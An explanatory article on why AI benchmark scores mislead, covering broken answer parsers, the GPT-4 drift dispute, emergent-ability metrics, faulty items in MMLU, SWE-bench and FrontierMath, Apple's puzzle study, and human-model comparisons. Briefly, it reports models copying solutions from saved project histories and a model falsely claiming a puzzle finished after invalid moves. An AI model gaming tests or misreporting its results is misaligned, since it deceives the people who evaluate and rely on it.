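DeepSeek models gained so much because they usually put the final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command that the old program couldn't read. The old program rejected a much larger share of correct answers from some model families than from others, so it also ranked the models in the wrong order. After rescoring, Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking. The top four models on the overall leaderboard, which combined several tests, stayed the same, but many others moved, some by 200 places or more.

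A developer whose software needs that exact closing sentence could defend the old scores, because the five examples had shown the models what to write. Hugging Face objected that the test was supposed to measure mathematics. More lenient scoring can also accept wrong answers. Math-Verify accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is fine for most purposes but not if the problem asks for an exact value. Hugging Face published the gains but not how many wrong answers the new program accepts.

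### Had GPT-4 got worse?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that were "directly executable" fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had let the model deteriorate, and the paper spread quickly as confirmation.

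In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that neither result showed a loss of capability. For the code test, Chen and colleagues gave the model 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and told it to write only code. The June version wrapped its code in triple quotation marks, which many chat programs use to format code. Chen's team sent each reply unedited to LeetCode's automatic judge, and the quotation marks stopped the code from running.

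A pass did show that the code was correct, because LeetCode accepts a program only if it passes the site's tests. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore not quite right to write that the test did not check correctness. A failure, however, could mean either a bad program or a good one inside quotation marks.

The prime number test had a different fault. All 500 of its numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. A model that answers "prime" every time scores 100% on a list of primes, 0% on a list of composites and 50% on an even mixture, without doing any arithmetic. When the models showed some working,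 they typically listed the possible divisors and then stated that none divided the number, without doing the divisions.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper, and *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in 2024. They added a second score for the code, calculated after removing everything that wasn't code:

| Model | March, as written | March, code only | June, as written | June, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
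| GPT-4 | 52% | 52% | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 46% | 2% | 48% |

By the second score, GPT-4 had got better at programming.

They also added composite numbers to the prime test, and on the revised test GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always answered "composite" would score about the same as the June version. The March version scored too high to have always answered "prime", so it must have recognised many of the composites. These were probably easier to spot than the ones used by Narayanan and Kapoor, who excluded every even number.

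A new task asked the models to count happy numbers. A number is happy if summing the squares of its digits, then doing the same to each result, eventually gives 1. The March version scored 83.6% when told to reason step by step and 27.0% without that instruction. The June version scored 35.2% with the instruction and 32.0% without it, and usually answered that there was exactly one happy number. The model's response to the step-by-step prompt had changed, but this doesn't show that no other prompt would have worked. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor maintained that there was no evidence of lost capability, and said that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out.

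A formatting change can still break software built on GPT-4. A program that ran the model's code directly would have failed in June. Chen and colleagues also asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and the share of replies that followed the instruction fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June because the June version capitalised the first letter. The June version did better inside a question-answering agent that expects a fixed reply format, where GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March example, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the agent's software couldn't read the reply and returned an error.

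### All-or-nothing marks and sudden jumps

A program can read a reply perfectly and still give a misleading picture of what the model can do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps out of 20 | Answers with all 20 steps right |
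|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The model improves steadily, from four errors in the first row to almost none in the last, but a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers shows near-total failure and then a steep rise.

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is rarely exactly true. If a model gets every step right in 95% of problems and every step wrong in the rest, its accuracy per step is still 95%, but 95% of its full answers are also correct.

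The same arithmetic underlies a dispute about emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described as abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. On some tests, scores stay near zero or at the level of guessing as models grow, then climb sharply. If abilities really appear this way, a developer can't foresee what the next model will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

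Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and the answer has $L$ tokens, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L \qquad\qquad \text{token edit distance} \approx L(1-p)$$

Token edit distance is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the reply into the key. As $p$ rises smoothly with model size, edit distance falls smoothly, while accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

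"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. With exact matching, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance showed gradual improvement instead.

When researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right, more often than expected by chance. A small test can miss this, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

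Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. Over 92% of them appeared under two metrics, exact matching and a multiple-choice mark that is either 1 or 0. Both metrics are common on BIG-Bench, so this share alone is weak evidence that they cause the jumps. The results from Google's LaMDA models are better evidence. On tasks where the models' multiple-choice marks had jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

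In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people often want exactly correct answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and giving 37 partial credit for being close is arbitrary and doesn't help them. This is a good reason to use exact scoring when deciding whether a model can do a job, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that a score of zero can hide steady progress. Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but he had seen no substantial evidence that the smooth metric could predict when exact accuracy would rise.

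Token edit distance is also a flawed measure of arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487. The answer is 9724, and a model that writes 2724 is one token away from it but wrong by 7,000. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and did not track exact accuracy closely.

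Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and scores on all three still rose sharply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, C-Eval, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability they gave to the correct option had the same threshold, even though it can rise by any amount. General difficulty with multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain this, because the same models improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format.

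*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The arithmetic results show that a jump in exact scores can come from the metric alone, but Du and colleagues' results show that a smoother metric doesn't always remove the jump.

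## What happens when the test item is wrong or impossible?

Even a scoring program that works correctly gives a false result if the test item is faulty. People write an item's question and its answer key or checking program, and they make mistakes in both.

### Four faulty items

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. One chemistry question in the multiple-choice test MMLU asks how many energy levels a manganese-55 nucleus can have. A nucleus with spin $I$ has $2I + 1$ levels in a magnetic field, and manganese-55 has a spin of 5/2, so the answer is 6. The options are 3, 5, 8 and 4. None is correct, so a model that calculates the right answer still has to guess.

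A question can also be ambiguous, or leave out part of what the test requires. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model has to repair a fault in a project's code from a written description, and hidden tests then check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, in which the original programmer had fixed three separate problems with one function. The description covers only one of them, but the hidden tests cover all three. Models often made the described repair correctly and failed because they hadn't made the other two.

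In another SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests are stricter than the instructions. The description asks the model to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name. A working repair that uses a different name fails because the tests crash before they check anything.

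Some tasks have no solution. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models a puzzle in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. An actor may never be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, no sequence of crossings obeys that rule, so every reply scored zero.

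### Why bad items matter more as models improve

Suppose that 4% of a test's keys are wrong, and that a model's answer never matches a wrong key by accident. A perfect model then scores 96%. If a model is as likely to know the answer on a badly keyed item as on any other, the share of its failures that come from the key depends on how good it is:

| Items the model can solve | Score | Failures | Share of failures due to wrong keys |
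|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 6% |
| 80% | 76.8% | 23.2% | 14% |
| 95% | 91.2% | 8.8% | 43% |
| 99% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 80% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 100% |

The bad keys hardly matter for the weakest model in the table, but they cause about four in five failures for a model that scores 95%. They also make progress look smaller, because a model that cuts its own errors from 5% of items to 1% gains less than 4 points. A score above 96% would be suspicious, since the model must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. Most likely, those answers were in its training data.

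### MMLU and the "platinum" benchmarks

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual review of 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. The reviewers labelled each faulty question by type of error and checked the error against the question's original source where they could find it. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked did. If a perfect model lost a mark for every faulty question, it would score about 93.5%. The real ceiling is probably a little higher, because a model can often guess what a badly worded question means. The reviewers also tried to correct the errors automatically, using their labels as a guide, and found this difficult.

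Models can still fail questions after a benchmark's errors have been corrected. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems. On the original tests, testers who knew about the errors could easily have blamed these failures on wrong answer keys.

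### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing the original SWE-bench. It had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500 that seemed sound. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems.

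It ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They judged 59.4% of the 138 to be flawed:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the solution that the description doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
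| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| **All flawed problems** | **59.4%** | **82** |

The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum, because nobody audited 362 of the 500. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tests are flawed, which would be about 297 problems, more than three times as many as the engineers found.

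If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. However, OpenAI had identified 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that wasn't trained on Django's release notes is likely to fail this task, however skilled it is.

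OpenAI concluded that scores on the benchmark increasingly depended on how much of it a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting them. The Decoder noted a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. That is a reason to be cautious about the conclusion, but anyone can check the faulty items described above, which OpenAI published.

### SWE-bench Pro, five months later

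OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately. In the first, AI agents ran the code and investigated why attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This group counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers looked at each task, and the group counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

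The pass rate shows that the broken tasks aren't all impossible. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if only 200 are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

Some of those passes come from tests that check too little and accept incomplete repairs. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed, remembered or looked up what those tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the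 projects' saved histories.

### Why auditing only the failures isn't enough

The audit of SWE-bench Verified could not have found many tests that check too little. If a wrong repair passes the tests every time, o3 appears to solve the problem consistently, so reviewers never see it. An audit that starts from failures therefore misses items that accept wrong answers, even though it finds items that reject correct ones.

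Correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate. Suppose that 10 items out of 100 reject every answer and another 10 accept every answer. A model that can solve half of all items gets 40 of the 80 sound items right, fails the 10 that reject everything and passes the 10 that accept everything, so it scores 50%, which is correct. If an audit of the failures then removes the 10 items that reject everything, the score rises to 50 out of 90, or 56%.

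To find both kinds, reviewers have to examine items whether or not models failed them, as the MMLU reviewers did. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of every task in SWE-bench Pro, which put the share that models can't fairly solve at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

### FrontierMath's corrections

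FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the numbers behind that figure:

| Problems | Before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
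|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The changelog doesn't separate wrong answer keys from other errors, so 42% is not the share of wrong keys. Epoch was also checking its own benchmark, which OpenAI had funded. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reported that every model's score rose after the correction and that the ranking stayed broadly the same. If so, the old version had underrated all the models without much favouring any one developer.

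Very hard tests are especially prone to wrong or impossible items because few people can check the answers. Strong models can now help check them. OpenAI found that its agents detected the same broad kinds of fault in SWE-bench Pro as the engineers did, although the agents were less likely to call a task broken.

### Apple's puzzles and the reported collapse

The unsolvable river crossings came from a study that newspapers including The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered in June 2025. Shojaee and most of the other researchers worked at Apple. They tested reasoning models on puzzles because the models may have seen the usual mathematics tests in training, and because they could enlarge a puzzle without changing its rules.

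| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^N - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Take $N$ pairs of actors and agents across a river | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange $N$ blocks from two stacks into one | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

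Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the last two with a limit of 64,000 tokens per reply. A simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell as each puzzle grew and then collapsed to nearly zero, at around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

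The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Lawsen, who let Anthropic's Claude Opus do most of the writing, later said that the paper was a joke full of errors, as The Decoder reported. To explain why so many people believed it, he said in a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) that a researcher had told him conference reviewers regularly see serious submissions of about that quality. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the rebuttal because it was a joke and contained errors, but the paper was right that some of the puzzles were unsolvable.

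### The river crossings

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for when the puzzle has a solution. A boat that holds four or more people can always get everyone across. A smaller boat that holds $k$ people works only if there are at most $2k - 1$ pairs. With a boat for three, the limit is five pairs.

A short program would have caught the mistake. With six pairs, the 12 people and the boat can each be on either bank, so there are at most $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ arrangements. A computer can search all of them almost instantly and find that no sequence of permitted crossings reaches the goal.

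In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that their finding survived because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first illegal move at around the fourth. This is a good defence of the reported collapse, since the impossible puzzles only added zeros after accuracy had already bottomed out. It also leaves Lawsen without evidence for his claim that the models scored zero for correctly recognising the puzzles as unsolvable, because he showed no replies in which they did so.

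Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle, with ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with two-person boats, even on the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed. It struggled most with four and five pairs in a three-person boat. So the three-pair failures were real failures of particular models, not a limit of reasoning models in general.

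Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present this as a sign of strong reasoning, but it is a weaker sign than it looks, because a model only needs to find one routine and keep count. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. Partners are never separated, so the rule about agents never applies.

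### How many disks fit in the output limit?

The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, but the list of moves may be too long to write down. To move $N$ disks, you move the top $N-1$ disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and put the others back on top of it. If $M(N)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1$$

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general $2^N - 1$. Lawsen measured about 10 tokens per move in the format that Apple's prompt required.

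| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, once |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

The output limit has to cover a model's working as well as its answer. The prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution, and a model that wrote out the 12-disk list twice would exceed the limit. Any model that had to list every move was certain to fail with 13 or more disks. Shojaee and colleagues also removed those sizes in their revision.

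The first version of Lawsen's paper put the limit much lower. It assumed that the model had to repeat the whole list of moves so far after every move, which takes about $5M^2$ tokens for $M$ moves, or about 20,000 tokens for six disks and 81,000 for seven. The output limit then appeared to fall almost exactly where the models collapsed, which made the argument look convincing. Readers pointed out that the models did not write their solutions that way. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit.

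He then argued that the models chose to stop early. In another person's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain a list that is correct but incomplete, but not the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found near the beginning of the solutions. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, when the model had written only about 500 tokens of its answer.

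They also tested whether random sampling caused the errors. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks. It did slightly better with the usual sampling, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Because one wrong move makes the whole solution count as wrong, an error rate of 1% per move would leave only about 8% of eight-disk solutions correct.

Lawsen's remaining experiment changed the task by asking several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to measure whether a model can carry out many steps in order. Their own results fit both positions, because the models did no better when the prompt contained the full algorithm.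 The models could not reliably follow the method for hundreds of moves, even though they could produce it.

Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on what the test is for. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools chatbots normally have, such as the ability to run code. If the goal is to solve the puzzle, a program is a good answer, and the original test underrated the models. But the list of moves is a better test of how long a model can work without making a mistake, at least for puzzles small enough that the list fits in the model's output.

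### Failures that remained

Two groups ruled out the output limit as an explanation and still found the collapse. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks and still failed consistently from about eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

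Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested up to eight disks and confirmed that no reply ran out of tokens. They then connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that tracked the disks, blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each move. The models collapsed even earlier than when they wrote the whole solution at once, because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain. They also copied Lawsen's mistaken formula for the token limit, but this doesn't affect their results.

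*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was given a seven-disk puzzle that takes at least 127 moves. At move 23 it tried to put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves until move 63, then stated that all the disks had reached the third peg. The puzzle was solvable, the instructions were clear and the full answer would have fitted easily, so none of the four faults explains the result.

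These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may manage more disks. Researchers still use the puzzles, but with better controls. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy in the prompt and asks it to write the position of the pieces after every move, which shows whether an error began with choosing the wrong move or with losing track of the board.

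## Do humans and models take the same test?

Researchers often compare a model's score with people's scores on the same items. If the people do much better, researchers can't safely conclude that the model lacks an ability the people have unless both took the test under comparable conditions, with similar instructions, practice, motivation and ways to answer.

Unequal conditions can produce a large gap in scores on their own. Suppose people and a model can each solve 90% of the items, but the test fails to credit 5% of the people's correct answers and 30% of the model's. If it credits no wrong answers, the people score 85.5% and the model scores 63%.

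### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study infants have faced this problem for decades. In experiments, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about falling objects. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be because their hands are clumsy.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that machines deserve the same care, and applied the linguists' distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does) to them. In one of his examples, image-recognition networks label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks have to pick one of a fixed set of labels, even when the answer seems bizarre. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a short list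 of the same labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

Firestone suggested three ways to make comparisons fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The third is the most open to dispute. People can recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrinks past a critical size, then suddenly fail. Networks got worse only gradually on the same crops, which suggested that they recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But those crops came from experiments on people, and when other researchers selected crops to suit the networks, the networks failed suddenly too. However, this meant that people and networks were tested on different crops, and Firestone concedes that needing different crops is itself a difference.

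A critic could also object that the distinction excuses every failure, because a defender can always blame one more constraint. Firestone answered with two cases in which a gap with humans remained even under a fair test. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In the other case, image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Few constraints are left to blame for either result, though a more accommodating test might still reverse it.

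### Anthropocentric bias

Firestone's evidence comes mainly from image recognition. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) extended the argument to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They observed that researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence, but seldom consider that a competent model can fail.

They call this mistake auxiliary oversight. A second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's success because the model works differently from a person. A model with a general method of addition can add even if no human uses that method, unlike a model that has memorised a huge table of sums and fails on any sum outside it.

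Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the right standard for judging models, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human text. They accept human thought as a starting point for investigation, but not as a standard that every competent system must meet.

Their definition of competence, the capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, is harder to defend because it doesn't limit how much help those conditions may include. A dispute over letter puzzles shows the problem. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on them. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied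 that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly unless they can run code.

Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. A critic could answer that finding the letter "two further on" in an unfamiliar order is part of understanding the analogy. A separate counting test would help. If a model can count positions in a shuffled alphabet when that is the whole task, counting can't explain its failure on the analogies.

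### Training for people, none for models

The clearest case of unequal conditions involves nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man who the guards know holds are on the table." The verb "are" must agree with "keys", although "man" and "guards" both come between them. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did.

As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lampinen (2023) noticed that the human participants had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. He repeated the task with a short prompt containing a few examples. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

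The examples gave the models information, and perhaps even taught them the answer, but the people had also practised, with feedback. The original gap therefore can't show that people have an ability the models lack. The new result doesn't show that the two are equal either, because a few examples in a prompt are not the same amount of practice as a training session.

### Can a model know grammar that it can't report?

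Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and ChatGPT whether English sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
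| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% |

A model that always answered "yes" would score 50%. The figures for davinci3 imply that it was right about 95% of the time on grammatical sentences and only about 17% of the time on ungrammatical ones. The models also changed their answers when asked again. People were much more accurate than the models on the ungrammatical sentences, and their answers became more consistent when questions were repeated. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

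Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that this task also tests whether a model understands the phrase "grammatically correct". They wrote a partner for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and checked which of the two the model found more probable. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

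$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Take the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", with invented numbers:

| Measure | "has" | "have" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verb after "Every child" | 0.04 | 0.001 | Prefers the correct sentence |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the sentence is correct | 0.70 | 0.60 | Answers "yes" to both |

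If "studied" is equally likely after either verb, the first sentence is 40 times as probable as the second. The model passes this test but gets only one of the two yes-or-no questions right. Matching the sentences matters because length and rare words lower a sentence's probability whether or not its grammar is correct.

On this measure, the models were at or near 100% on every type of sentence except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People scored only 47.1% on center-embedded sentences. People's judgements tended to favour the likelier sentence in a pair more strongly when the difference in probability was larger.

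Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It counts "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted sentences of that type.

The people in the original study had also received a clearer instruction. Their screen told them to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply in any form. Hu and colleagues reran the test with the human instruction. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model but davinci2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the people. But davinci2 and davinci3 were still close to chance, so unequal instructions don't explain their failure.

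*Applying different evaluation standards to humans vs. Large Language Models overestimates AI performance* is the original authors' published reply, cited in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025). The objection in its title is fair for the probability test, because the people judged one sentence at a time and might also have done better with a partner sentence beside it. It doesn't apply to the rerun, in which people and models had the same question and the same two replies.

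Dentella and colleagues had already argued more broadly in their 2023 paper that if defenders can reject any test that works for humans as unsuitable for models, the claim that models have human-like language can never be proved false. This is a good argument against rejecting tests after the fact, but models can also fail the probability test, because a model that hadn't learned a rule would prefer the wrong sentence about half the time.

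The two sides were partly measuring different things. The older models couldn't reliably judge grammar when asked, which matters to anyone who wants a model to correct essays. But their probabilities show that they had learned many of the grammatical distinctions, so their poor judgments are weak evidence of a lack of grammatical knowledge.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) supports this distinction with a broader experiment. It compared six models' direct probabilities with their answers to three kinds of question, on tasks that involved predicting words, judging whether a word was plausible, and judging grammar. Direct measurement generally did as well as questioning or better, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy therefore warned against treating a failure under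 questioning as conclusive. But testers can't always measure probabilities directly, because developers may restrict access to them, as OpenAI did with arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, which includes yes/no/maybe questions, newer models tended to have a weaker bias towards "yes" than older ones. This lowered their scores, because "yes" was the correct answer to a disproportionate number of the questions.

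### Why smaller models lose more

If a tester only wants to know whether a model has learned the grammar, asking it to judge a sentence explicitly adds an auxiliary task demand. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) examined whether such demands hurt weak models most, just as they hurt young children most. They tested each ability in two ways on 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

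| Ability | Higher demands | Lower demands | Smaller gap in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies between groups of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes |
| Trick word problems | Write the answer | Compare the correct answer with the tempting one | Not statistically significant |
| Predicting a passage's last word | Answer a question about the next word | Read the word's probability directly | Yes |
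| Grammar | Say whether sentence 1 or 2 is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes |

In the grammar task, the harder version requires a model to interpret the question, compare the sentences, keep track of the result and attach it to the number 1 or 2. Hu and Frank suggest that larger models have more resources for these extra steps. A small model may encode which sentence is better and still output the wrong number. Hu and Frank did not look inside the models to confirm this.

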